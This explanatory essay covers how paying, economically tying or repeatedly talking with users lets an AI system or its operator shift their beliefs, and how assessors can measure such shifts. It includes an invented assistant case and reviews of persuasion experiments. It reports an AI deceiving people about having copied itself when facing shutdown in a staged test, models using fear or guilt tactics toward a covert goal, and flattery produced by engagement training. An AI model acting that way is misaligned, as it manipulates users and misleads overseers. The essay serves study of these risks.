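# How payment, dependence and repeated interaction with AI systems can change what people believe

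## The three routes of influence and what counts as a change of belief

People now turn to AI systems for advice, company, news and help with their work, and the replies can change what they believe. Most research on this deals with argument. Someone talks with a chatbot for a few minutes while it argues for a position, and the researchers check whether the person's opinion has changed. But an AI system or its operator can also affect people by paying them, by becoming something they need in order to earn a living, or by talking with them for months. The operator is the company, group or person who builds, instructs or deploys the system and can set its aims. Any of these routes may change what people say, but it is usually harder to tell whether they change what people think.

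The worry is older than ChatGPT. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, people in AI safety circles began to speculate about persuasion software, such as a chatbot that a company first tunes to keep users talking and later retunes to push a view. Their scenarios were fairly restrained, with persuasion tools improving gradually, better defences partly offsetting the gains, and society losing some of its ability to notice and solve its problems.

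In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes emphasized how much time a persuader spends with someone. Short messages from untrusted strangers seldom change people's minds about things that matter, which Barnes thought was to be expected because evolution probably selected strongly against being easy to manipulate. Friends and partners likely have far more influence, but their time is limited, unlike that of an AI companion or assistant. For each of these two products, Barnes estimated a 30% chance that a version with strong influence over its user's opinions would become feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, but called the numbers "very made-up".

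### An invented case

Suppose a company runs an assistant called Tally. Tally gives users credits for small tasks, such as answering surveys or writing short posts. Users can spend the credits on groceries and phone bills. Tally also finds them paid work, mostly translation and data entry, and the company takes a commission. It remembers a year of conversations.

One user, Mara, earns about a third of her income through Tally. The company opposes a bill that would regulate work platforms like its own. A year ago Mara mildly favoured the bill. Now she tells people it would hurt workers, and she has earned credits for writing four posts that say so.

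### Belief and compliance

A belief is what a person privately takes to be true. Compliance is saying or doing what somebody wants without a change of belief. If Tally's company only wants the posts, it doesn't need to convince Mara of anything, because the credits are enough to get her to write them. People can take a bribe without changing their beliefs. The four posts therefore give an assessor very little evidence about what Mara believes.

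In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes distinguished beliefs that strongly inform what people do from beliefs they profess for a social purpose, such as showing membership of a group. Barnes thought professed beliefs were easier to change and less consequential, but noted that the more people profess something for show, the more likely others are to take it seriously. Mara's posts could therefore change her readers' minds even if they don't change her own.

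Researchers can't observe a belief directly, so they ask people to state it, usually on a scale, and the difference between two such measurements is the belief shift. A stated answer can change even when the belief doesn't, because participants guess what the study or its sponsor wants (a demand effect) or think the payer is watching. Mara's answer would be better evidence of what she believes if she gave it in private, to someone with no connection to the company, after the credits had stopped.

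Watching what people do is no simple way out. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recorded stated views and actions separately in 10,101 people, some of whom talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro while others read static cards. In the health task, which concerned invented food supplements, the groups differed in how their stated views moved. The researchers detected no difference in willingness to consult an adviser or to give up bonus money for a trial. People can shift their answers without acting on them, just as they can act without believing. (The health scale also recorded which supplement people preferred. That is close to a belief about which one is better, but it isn't quite the same thing.)

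### How each route could work

**Payment** can change what people believe by first getting them to act or argue a certain way. Mara gets credits for a post against the bill. To write it, she looks only for arguments against the bill and puts them in her own words. She may end up convincing herself, which psychologists call self-persuasion. She may also dislike seeing herself as someone who says false things for money, which makes it convenient to conclude that what she wrote is true. That would be motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in the way that suits one's interests or self-image. The money could equally prevent a change of belief, because Mara can explain the post by saying "I did it for the credits" and doesn't need to believe what she wrote.

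There is some AI evidence for the middle of this chain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with an AI system suggesting text. The writers' own opinions moved about 13 percentage points towards the suggested ones, and fewer than 30% noticed that the suggestions leaned one way. But the writers were getting help with writing, not being paid to take a side, and reading the suggestions, rather than arguing for them, may have changed their opinions. On payment by an AI system, the report raises only the possibility that agents that can buy things could order presents for the people they want to influence. Evidence on the rest of the chain has to come largely from experiments without AI.

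**Economic dependence** means relying on a system or its operator for income, work or services that are hard to replace. Having that stake can affect what people pay attention to, or make them grateful or afraid, and this can change their beliefs even if nobody pays them for an opinion or asks for one. Mara depends partly on work from Tally to pay her rent, so she reads the company's notices about the bill carefully and skims the unions' replies. She is grateful for the work. She may also suspect that Tally sends fewer jobs to critics, whether or not it does.

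The last link is the doubtful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) takes an example from a 1986 book on informed consent by Faden, Beauchamp and King. A patient agrees to take a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise, and because agreeing should improve their relationship. The medical case for the drug has not convinced him, so his stake and his fear lead him to comply without changing his belief. Mara could likewise keep quiet about the bill for years and still favour it. The patient is a philosophers' illustration, and most of the evidence on this route also has to be extrapolated from settings without AI.

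**Repeated interaction** can change beliefs through many small shifts that add up as users come to trust the system more and check it less. *Risks from AI persuasion* sketches how this might happen with an assistant. The assistant is reliable on everyday matters where the user can check its answers, so she starts to trust it on matters where she can't. She lets it summarise the news and finds it hard to switch to another product. By then the assistant influences both the evidence she sees and the conclusions she draws.

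A shift of one point a week on a 100-point scale would go unnoticed in any single conversation, but it would add up to about fifty points in a year if none of it wore off. Some of it surely would. Barnes answered that no single conversation has to persuade anyone permanently, as long as people come back before the effect fades.

Studies of AI support parts of this chain. Bengio and colleagues review work on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In one randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Recent research suggests that people find AI content more persuasive when they interact with the system for longer and in more personal ways.

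Emotional dependence, meaning relying on a system for comfort or company so much that it is hard to stop, could strengthen the effect. OpenAI has reported signs of heightened attachment in about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which would be roughly a million people out of 700 million. Studies of companion products disagree, and some find no measurable effect on emotional dependence. There are few long studies, so evidence for a claim about what happens over a year is limited.

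In a product like Tally, the routes also reinforce one another. Mara comes back every day for the credits, the daily use builds her trust in Tally, and that trust makes it easier for her to hand over more of her work to it.

### Who does the influencing

An operator may change users' beliefs on purpose, and there have been attempts to do this. Bengio and colleagues list malicious actors who used AI to try to change political opinions or extract money, and companies that are starting to put sponsored content into chatbot conversations. They found little systematic evidence that such manipulation is widespread or more effective than what humans write. AI providers that investigated influence campaigns found few signs that people widely shared the output. This may be partly because getting content in front of people costs more than producing it. That explanation is less reassuring about an assistant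 like Tally, which already has an audience.

Experiments show that a model may manipulate users with little instruction from the operator. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a covert goal in their public policy task. When they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one. When they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8% still did. Some developers try to rule this out. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models allows businesses that deploy Claude to restrict what it does for users, but says they should not turn it against users' basic interests. It says Claude should refuse to use tactics such as false urgency, emotional exploitation and threats against users. The constitution describes intended behaviour, so an assessor would still have to test whether Claude behaves that way.

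An operator may also change what people believe without intending any particular change. If developers train a product to win approval or keep people using it, that training can reward flattery and agreement. Multiple studies in the review by Bengio and colleagues found that products optimised for engagement can foster psychological dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs. The effects therefore have some observational support, but it is less certain how far the training produces them. The review says that learning from human feedback "may" reward models for manipulating users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the general reason to expect this, using recommender systems as its example. A system that can influence people with little effort will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward depends on what they do. Tally's company, for example, might never have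 mentioned the bill to its engineers. Tally may simply have agreed with Mara when she complained about paperwork one evening.

The remaining possibility is a system that pursues a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which researchers told Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that it would soon be shut down and replaced. The model gave evasive answers about having copied itself to another server. This shows that a model can mislead people to protect a goal, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the instruction to defend it. So far, only argument and staged tests of this kind support the idea that a deployed assistant might try to change its users' beliefs over months to serve a goal that nobody gave it.

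### Persuasion and manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" broadly, to mean any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses honest reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation works by concealment or by exploiting a weakness. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, but they note that researchers disagree about how to tell it from legitimate influence.

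They disagree because every simple test gets some cases wrong. If manipulation must be hidden, then nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure don't qualify, since the target can easily notice them. If it means any influence that doesn't go through reason, then it includes dressing up for a job interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses these objections and several more. Defining manipulation as trickery fits Iago but leaves out emotional blackmail, while defining it as pressure leaves out pure misdirection. Some philosophers therefore count either deception or playing on a weakness as manipulation, and the definition above does the same.

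Real conversations also mix different kinds of influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) calls the distinction hard to sustain in practice. Its example is a fitness coach, who may cite sound evidence on exercise and still pressure a client in other ways. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that manipulation "often" operates covertly.

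Many definitions of manipulation require intent, and it is unclear what intent would be for a language model. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adopts a modest standard, under which a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A product that came to flatter users because flattery earned good ratings might not meet that standard, even if it affects users in the same way as a product that does.

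Whether Tally is manipulative depends on the definition used. Open payment for a post is an incentive, and it is hard to call it manipulation if Mara knows who pays and why. It is easier to call it manipulation if the company presents the posts as writing practice while hoping that writing them will change the writers' own beliefs. A hint that critics get less work conceals nothing, but it exploits her need for income, and it becomes coercion if the threat is severe enough. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a wrong in its process even when it fails, whereas Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

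### What an assessor has to find out about Tally

- Has Mara's belief changed, or only what she says and writes? The posts can't settle this.
- Would it have changed anyway? She also reads the news and talks to friends, and some of the arguments against the bill may be good ones.
- Which route made the difference? Users who earn credits but get no work through Tally, or who have the work but no long history of conversations, would help to separate them.
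- Did the company instruct Tally to oppose the bill, did training for approval or use produce the effect, or did the system have some other goal?
- What did Mara know about the company's interest, and did Tally lean on her fear of losing work?
- How large is the shift, how long does it last, and how many users have moved in the same direction? A few points each across a million users could matter more than one convert.
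- What would it cost her to leave, and which safeguards would reduce the influence without taking away the income?

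## Measuring a change of belief

Nobody can now establish whether Tally changed Mara's mind, because she kept no record of what she believed a year ago and might have turned against the bill anyway. But an assessor can find out whether Tally changes the minds of people like her by running an experiment with new users. The experiment could test, for example, whether writing paid posts against the bill makes people believe that the bill would hurt workers.

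### Setting up the comparison

The assessor randomly chooses which users Tally offers the posts to. If users could choose for themselves, those who already disliked the bill would probably be more willing to write against it, so the writers would differ from everyone else before writing anything. With random selection, the groups differ only by chance. The assessor has to compare everyone who got the offer, including those who turned it down, with everyone who didn't, because excluding the people who declined would reintroduce self-selection.

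The choice of control group affects what the comparison can show. *Information Experiments* (Haaland, König and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a passive control group, which receives nothing, from an active one, which receives something different. It reviews experiments in which researchers give people facts, not experiments with AI, but the distinction applies here too. Tally's active control group could earn the same credits for posts about school meals. Both groups would then write, earn money and use the app, so a difference in their beliefs about the bill would have to come from what they wrote. A passive group that carries on as usual would show whether earning credits for anything at all makes people more favourable to the company's view.

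Every user rates the statement "this bill would hurt workers" from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree), once before the lottery and again after the writing. The first rating lets the assessor compare each person with themselves, which removes much of the variation between people. But it may also lead people to repeat their earlier answer to look consistent, or help them work out what the study is about. Haaland and colleagues cite evidence that these biases may not matter much, but they still recommend adding a different kind of question afterwards, such as a forecast of what platform workers will earn next year.

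A follow-up shows whether the shift lasts. For Tally, it should come some weeks after the credits stop. A longer wait gives a better test, but fewer people reply, which can bias the result. If users who dislike the company quit after writing for it, the remaining writers will look friendlier to its position than the original group was.

### Hiding the purpose of the survey

Random assignment doesn't remove the demand effect, because only the people paid to write against the bill get a hint of which answer the company would like.

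One way to estimate how much experimenter demand could matter is to create it deliberately. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants believed the researchers wanted and used the resulting shifts in their answers to put bounds on the effect. Across 11 classic tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which the authors considered modest. The experiments had around 19,000 participants but used laboratory games, and a worker who thinks the payer is watching may have much more reason to please.

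The other approach is to ask again in a survey that participants don't connect with the treatment. Haaland and colleagues describe researchers who recontact the same people for what looks like an independent study, with a different consent form and layout. The World Bank's Development Impact blog suggests having a different organisation and survey team run it. Jha and Shayo also used disguised surveys, in work relevant to economic dependence. For Tally, a polling firm could write to users outside the app and ask about ten political issues, with the bill as the seventh. At the end it could ask what they thought the survey was for. If many mention Tally, the disguise has failed. The method hides the survey's purpose from people who may already have had something hidden from them, so an ethics board should review it first.

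Some users may still be afraid to answer honestly. The assessor could then give each person a short list of statements and ask only how many they agree with. Half the lists include the statement about the bill. If those lists average 2.3 agreements and the others 1.8, about half the users agree with the statement. This method keeps each person's answer private, including Mara's, but it gives only a group estimate and needs more people than a direct question.

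### Paying for accurate answers

Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to state what they believe. The question needs an answer that someone can check, such as whether median pay on work platforms fell in the year after a neighbouring region passed the same law. Participants state a probability and earn a share of a prize equal to the quadratic score:

score = 1 − (outcome − stated probability)²

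The outcome is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Suppose the prize is $10 and a user believes there is a 30% chance that pay fell. If she states 30%, she earns $5.10 if pay fell and $9.10 if it didn't, so she expects $7.90 on average. If she states 70% to please the company, she earns $9.10 if pay fell and $5.10 if it didn't, so she expects only $6.30. Lying costs her $1.60 on average, so a 25-cent reward for agreeing with the company is too small to make it worthwhile.

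Her expected loss is $10 times the square of the gap between what she states and what she believes, so small lies cost her very little. If she believes 30%, stating 35% costs her an average of two and a half cents, and stating 51% costs 44 cents. A sponsor who offered her 50 cents for any answer above one half could get her to say 51%. The payment therefore deters large misstatements much better than small ones, though an assessor is often looking for shifts of only a few points.

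When people are paid for accurate probability estimates, those who dislike risk do better, by their own preferences, to shade their answers towards 50%. A common remedy is to keep the prize constant and let the score set the chance of winning it, but explaining such a rule in full can confuse people into answering less truthfully. It is usually enough to tell them that truthful answers give them the best chance of winning, and to offer the formula to anyone who asks. Paying for accuracy also encourages people to look up the answer, and the survey then measures their searching instead of their beliefs.

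Haaland and colleagues report that paying people for accurate answers can reduce partisan bias in stated beliefs but has limited effects outside politics. The bill is political, so these payments are probably worthwhile here. But they can't be used to check whether Mara thinks the bill is fair, because there is no outcome to score her answer against.

### Signed and absolute shifts

The assessor also has to decide what counts as movement. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people set a slider between 0% and 100% before and after reading an AI response. They separated switching sides from shifting in strength towards or away from the AI's position. Someone can switch sides by moving only from 51% to 49%, or stay on the same side after moving from 90% to 60%. A surprising number of answers went against the AI's position, often because people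 had misread which side it took, so it helps to ask participants what they thought the AI was saying.

A signed shift gives the size and direction of a change in belief, while an absolute shift gives only the size. These four invented users rated the statement that the bill would hurt workers, so a plus sign means that a user moved towards the company's view.

| User | Before | After | Signed shift | Absolute shift |
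|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 40 | 65 | +25 | 25 |
| Jon | 35 | 10 | −25 | 25 |
| Priya | 60 | 80 | +20 | 20 |
| Luis | 45 | 25 | −20 | 20 |
| **Mean** | 45 | 45 | **0** | **22.5** |

Everyone moved by at least 20 points, but the signed mean is close to zero because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. A system that told each user what they seemed to want to hear could produce this result. The signed mean is the right measure of whether the company is moving people toward its position, but it would not show that an assistant was pushing users apart.

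The absolute figure, however, is of very little use without the same figure from a control group, because people's answers vary even when their beliefs don't change. Suppose nobody changes their mind, and each answer has random, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two answers from the same person will then differ by about 11 points on average, and the assessor could report that as a mean absolute shift of 11 points. If Tally then pulled everyone 3 points towards the company, the signed mean would go from 0 to 3, but the absolute mean would only go from about 11.3 to 11.5.

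### How many people the study needs

Suppose the assessor wants to be able to detect a 3-point difference between two groups in their mean signed shift. Individual shifts have a standard deviation of 22 points. The study should have an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists (its power), with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The usual approximation for the number in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (22 ÷ 3)² ≈ 840

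The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a shift half as large, 1.5 points, takes four times as many people, or nearly 3,400 in each group. If 30% of people don't answer the follow-up, the assessor has to start with about 1,200 in each group to end up with 840.

The first measurement substantially reduces the number of people the assessor needs. If single answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the before and after answers correlate at 0.73, the shifts have a standard deviation of about 22 points. Without the first measurement, the assessor would need nearly 1,600 people in each group.

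Separating the routes requires more people. To test whether payment's effect is 3 points larger among people who depend on Tally for work, the assessor needs four groups of roughly 1,700, which is four times as many people in total.

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove demand effects from it. If the average bound of 0.13 standard deviations from de Quidt and colleagues applied to a measure with a standard deviation of 22, it would come to 2.9 points, almost as large as the shift this study is meant to find.

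### Following belief during a conversation

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation can't show when during it a person's belief changed. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a research platform that asks participants to rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100 after every message from the persuader. In the standard version, GPT-5 argued with each participant for four turns. It supported the claim if the participant's first rating was 50 or below and opposed it otherwise. The researchers counted movement towards GPT-5's side as positive.

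Moore and colleagues sorted the belief paths of 84 people into two groups. In one group, 44 people barely moved. The other 40 moved a long way early on and then partly drifted back, so an assessor who asked only at the end would miss the early peak. The two patterns may not be two kinds of people, because the clustering method, k-means, returns however many groups the researcher asks for. They also acknowledge that the split depends largely on how much people moved overall.

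People moved significantly further than the control group when they discussed standard claims, decisions from their own lives, or claims in a spoken conversation. But the control group had only 9 conversations, so it gives only a rough estimate of how far answers would have moved without persuasion. This matters because someone who gives an unusually high first answer by chance will tend to give a lower one next time. GPT-5 always argued against the side people started on, so this drift counts as persuasion unless it is subtracted.

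Asking people about their beliefs after every message may also change their answers. Moore and colleagues warn that it can encourage people to settle on a stable response. In a study of Tally, the assessor could question a random half of the users after every message and the other half only at the start and end, then check whether the two groups' final answers differ.

### Judging whether the change was legitimate

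A measured shift in belief can still be good. Perhaps Tally gave users accurate facts about the bill that they hadn't known. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an AI system's influence by comparing it with that of deliberative polls. In these polls, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, let them argue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The idea is that people can accept this process as fair even if they disagree about which way opinion should move.

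The experiment had 4,088 US participants and covered 65 policy proposals from four earlier polls. Three quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic with one of six AI models, and the rest chatted about travel. Individual views moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for general political questions and 1.30 for questions about AI policy. These are absolute figures, so they include noise. The better evidence is that views shifted significantly more among people who had discussed the policies than among those who had chatted about travel.

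Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. The association was statistically significant for both sets of questions, but not in the travel group. That contrast is weaker than it sounds because the travel group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with roughly 255, and noisier averages make any association harder to detect.

The larger problem is that a matching result doesn't show that the process was legitimate. A deliberative poll is legitimate because of how people come to change their minds, but the benchmark compares only where they end up. If a poll on the platform bill had moved people 4 points against it, Tally could produce the same shift with credits and hints about future work. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar shifts don't imply similar mechanisms. They also accept the reverse problem, that a model could move people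 away from the poll's result by telling them something true and useful that the poll left out.

A correlation across many questions can also miss steering on an important one. If a company steered users on only one of the 65 proposals, the one that affects its profits, the overall correlation would hardly change. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the shifts, so a system that moved everyone twice as far as the polls did could score just as well. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the models' only system instruction in the policy conversations was to keep their name and maker secret, so they had not been told to steer users.

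The process may also have differed. In the polls on general political questions, the standard deviation of people's views fell by 0.13 points. After the AI conversations it rose by 0.11 points, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may flatter users more than human opponents do, but they didn't test this.

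The benchmark seems more useful for flagging a possible problem than for ruling one out. If Tally's users move against the bill while people in a balanced discussion move towards it, the assessor has a good reason to investigate, especially since the company gains from the difference. If both groups move the same way, the assessor still has to look at what Tally did to its users.

### When simulated users can stand in for people

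Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, but language models can usefully play the users before the real study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes reading simulated respondents' reasoning to check whether different demographic groups would understand a survey question as intended, with people still answering the final survey.

Simulated users are much less reliable as evidence that a belief shift exists. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison of models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that hadn't been significant in people. An assessor who simulated the Tally study might well find an effect even if there was none in people.

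Simulating a change of belief depends heavily on knowing the person's starting belief. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK read Reddit comments, then had six models imitate each person. Given each person's real initial view, five of the models showed no significant bias in either direction, partly because their errors cancelled out. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average error, at 0.01 points on a five-point scale, but it missed individual answers by an average of 0.82 points. The models failed when they had to guess the initial views from demographic and personality data. They also changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Over many rounds, these errors could move the simulated beliefs further from real ones, which makes simulation a poor way to study a year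 of conversations.

Moore and colleagues found that a simulated target could be far too easy to persuade. One belief moved by 89 points out of 100 when the persuader only repeated its position, though it had hardly moved in response to GPT-5's arguments. The persuader that only repeated itself ranked first or second out of six against two ordinary simulated targets, but last against a target that stored its beliefs as linked probabilities and updated them by a fixed rule. A developer who relied on the wrong simulator could therefore misjudge which system is dangerous. The rule-based target also looked more human to an AI judge, but it predicted real people's final beliefs only slightly better than the ordinary targets did.

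Simulated answers can add precision if the assessor also has real ones. Suppose 200 real users shift by an average of 2 points, while a model predicts an average of 5 for the same people, which is 3 points too high. If the model predicts 4.5 for another 5,000 users from the same population, the corrected estimate is 1.5. Hullman and colleagues explain that this kind of calibration can give unbiased estimates under explicit assumptions, though the gain in precision may be modest where people's behaviour varies a lot.

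The assessor should be even more cautious about using simulated users to study payment and dependence. A model can play a user who earns a third of her income through Tally, but the model doesn't need the money. Neither Pohl and colleagues nor Moore and colleagues tested whether simulated users respond to financial pressure as people do.

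## Testing whether payment changes what people believe

Tally could pay Mara to say that the bill would hurt workers, to argue the point in her own words, to weigh the evidence and recommend a vote to other users, or just to read what the company has written about the bill. Money could affect her beliefs differently in each case, so an assessor needs to know what Tally pays for before choosing a test. None of the experiments that follow involved AI, so they suggest what to look for in a product like Tally but not how large the effect would be.

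### Paying people to state a view

Cognitive dissonance theory, which the social psychologist Leon Festinger developed in the 1950s, holds that people find contradictory thoughts unpleasant and look for ways to relieve the discomfort. Mara can explain away a false post if it earned her a lot of money. If it earned her almost nothing, she may find it more comfortable to decide that the post was true after all. The theory therefore predicts, counterintuitively, that a small payment should change beliefs more than a large one.

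In 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith had people do a boring task in a laboratory and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell others that it was enjoyable. Afterwards, the participants rated how interesting the task had been on a scale from −5 to 5. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports that the $1 group's ratings were 1.8 points higher than those of people who got nothing, while the $20 group's were only 0.4 points higher. Each comparison involved 40 people. If the result held generally, Tally's credits might change more minds at 25 cents a post than at $20.

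Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. An order, much like a large fee, gives people an excuse for saying something false. In 1983 Croyle and Cooper recruited 30 students who opposed an alcohol ban on their campus. Those who agreed to write an essay in favour of the ban changed their attitudes more than those who were told to write one. The effect was 2.4 standard deviations, several times the usual size in social psychology, but each group had only ten students.

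*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports an improved version of the induced-compliance experiment, in which people are led to act against their own view. It involved 4,898 students in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees and were told that a university committee would read them. One group was told that writing was completely up to them and signed a form confirming this, while the other was just told to start. A third group instead suggested other topics for the committee to look into. After no more than five minutes of writing, all the students rated the fee increase from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

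The students with a choice felt freer to refuse, but their attitudes were no more favourable. They rated the fee increase 2.60 on average, compared with 2.66 among students who had no choice, a difference of −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Any real effect of choice in this setting is therefore probably tiny. Writing the essay did affect attitudes, as students who had a choice and argued for higher fees ended up significantly more favourable to them than students who wrote about other topics.

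In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers, one of the two lead researchers, says that the effect of the essay tends to support the core of the theory, while Vaidis, the other, stresses that the effect of choice did not replicate. The essay result also has a simpler explanation. The students who argued for higher fees had just spent several minutes thinking of reasons for them, and the comparison group hadn't. Their own arguments could have influenced them without their feeling any discomfort about writing them. Even so, their score of 2.60 was still firmly on the side opposing higher fees.

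The replication didn't compare payments, so it can't show whether Festinger and Carlsmith were right about $1 and $20. But it weakens the case for their explanation, because choice was supposed to work in much the same way as a small reward. An assessor shouldn't assume that small credits are especially persuasive, or that large ones are safe because users can say they did it for the money.

Researchers in the older studies usually excluded people who refused to write the essay or who slipped in arguments for their own side, sometimes about a fifth of the group. These people were probably the hardest to convince, so excluding them makes writing look more persuasive than it is. Vaidis and colleagues kept them in the main analysis. An assessor who studied only users whose posts Tally had accepted would make the same mistake as the older studies.

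### Paying people to argue

Arguing for a bill takes more work than repeating a sentence someone else wrote. A person who has looked for reasons on only one side may then judge the bill by whichever reasons come to mind most easily. Writers can persuade themselves this way without feeling bad about anything.

Schwardmann and colleagues looked for this effect at four international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each team a side of the motion. In total, 473 debaters from 58 countries argued about 19 motions, such as whether to regret the EU's freedom of movement. They had 15 minutes to prepare and could not do research. They answered survey questions just before the debate and again after an hour of argument.

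The researchers asked debaters how likely it was that certain statements were true. Each statement could be checked and, if true, would help one side. For the motion on freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area. The debaters also estimated how likely it was that teams on one side would win most of the parallel debates, and divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. They answered different factual questions before and after the debate, so they couldn't repeat their earlier answers to look consistent.

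| What the researchers measured | Gap between the two sides before the debate | The same gap in standard deviations | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts (0–100) | 7.2 points | 0.26 | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in one side's case (0–100) | 5.9 points | 0.23 | 7.9 points |
| Donation choice (nine steps) | 0.1 steps, not significant | 0.05 | 0.2 steps |

Preparing one side of an argument for 15 minutes was enough to change what people thought the facts were. At the online tournaments, the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day, and the gap between the two sides was still about 80% as large as right after the debates. They couldn't contact the debaters later, so nobody knows how large the gap was after a month.

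The seven-point gap is between people who argued for a motion and people who argued against it. The competition judges, who had no side to defend, answered roughly in the middle, which suggests that each side had moved by only three or four points. This smaller figure is the better guide to what might happen to Mara, because the assessor would compare her with someone who wrote about school meals.

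The debaters may have just been sticking to their side in front of the researchers. To discourage this, the researchers paid for accurate answers, and at the online tournaments they randomly varied the prize between 5 and 50 euros. The larger prize didn't noticeably shrink the gap in factual beliefs. This is weaker evidence that the debaters believed their answers than the tenfold increase suggests, because even with 50 euros at stake, their bias cost them only about 2 euros in expected winnings compared with the judges. The estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points less self-persuasion to about 7 points more. The larger prize could therefore have removed most of the gap of about 7.5 points without the study detecting it.

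Other evidence suggests that the debaters meant what they said. After the debate they listed more arguments for the opposing side than before, and the share of arguments they credited to their own side fell from 57.0% to 54.5%. They had listened to their opponents and were willing to say so, but the gap in their factual beliefs stayed roughly the same.

Debaters with more than the median years of experience persuaded themselves about the facts less than half as much as the others did, but their confidence that one side had the better case shifted about as much. Self-persuasion also varied a lot by topic, and was more than three times the average for a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism. A test on one bill might therefore be a poor guide to how paid posts affect beliefs about another subject.

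The effects were much smaller than those in laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues compared their average effect across the three measures, 0.18 standard deviations, with an average of 0.87 in seven earlier papers. They suggest that part of the difference could come from publication bias and from researchers choosing topics that leave plenty of room for self-persuasion. The debating figures are probably safer to use for planning than the laboratory ones.

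However, nobody paid the debaters for the side they took. They argued to win in front of expert judges and other debaters. Someone writing a post for credits may put in far less effort and think less about the arguments. If so, payment would get many more people to argue, but each of them might persuade themselves less.

### Paying people to judge or recommend

People who give advice for a commission are in a different position, because they are supposed to look at both options. An adviser who recommends the worse investment might know that it is worse, or the commission might have influenced how she read the evidence, so that she believes what she tells the client.

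In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) separated these possibilities by changing when advisers learned about the money. The advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and received a commission that depended on their choice. Some learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others afterwards. Those who learned about it first were more likely to give biased recommendations. If the commission had only led advisers to give dishonest recommendations, the timing shouldn't have mattered, because they could earn the same amount either way.

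The likely explanation is that people who know about the commission can interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of the investment that pays it and still think of themselves as honest, which is much harder once they have decided that the other investment is better. In the review by Schwardmann and colleagues, the share of advisers who believed that the client would prefer the investment with the commission differed by about 34 percentage points between the two orders. The experiment had 900 online participants, but they were not paid for answering this question truthfully.

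An older experiment, by Babcock and others in 1995, found a similar effect of timing in bargaining. Pairs of people took opposite sides in an invented court case and tried to agree on a settlement. Pairs who learned their sides before reading the case file disagreed more about what was fair and what a judge would award than pairs who learned them afterwards. The effects were about 1.1 and 0.9 standard deviations. An exact replication in 2019 found effects of about 0.6 and 0.4, roughly half as large but still substantial.

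Following her own advice may be the most convincing sign that an adviser believes it. In a 2017 experiment by Chen and Gesche, reviewed by Schwardmann and colleagues, some advisers earned a commission for recommending a particular asset. When they later chose for themselves, they were 17 percentage points more likely to buy it than advisers who had earned no commission. Real money was at stake, so buying the asset just to appear sincere could have cost them money. The estimate must be rough, though, because the experiment had only 99 participants.

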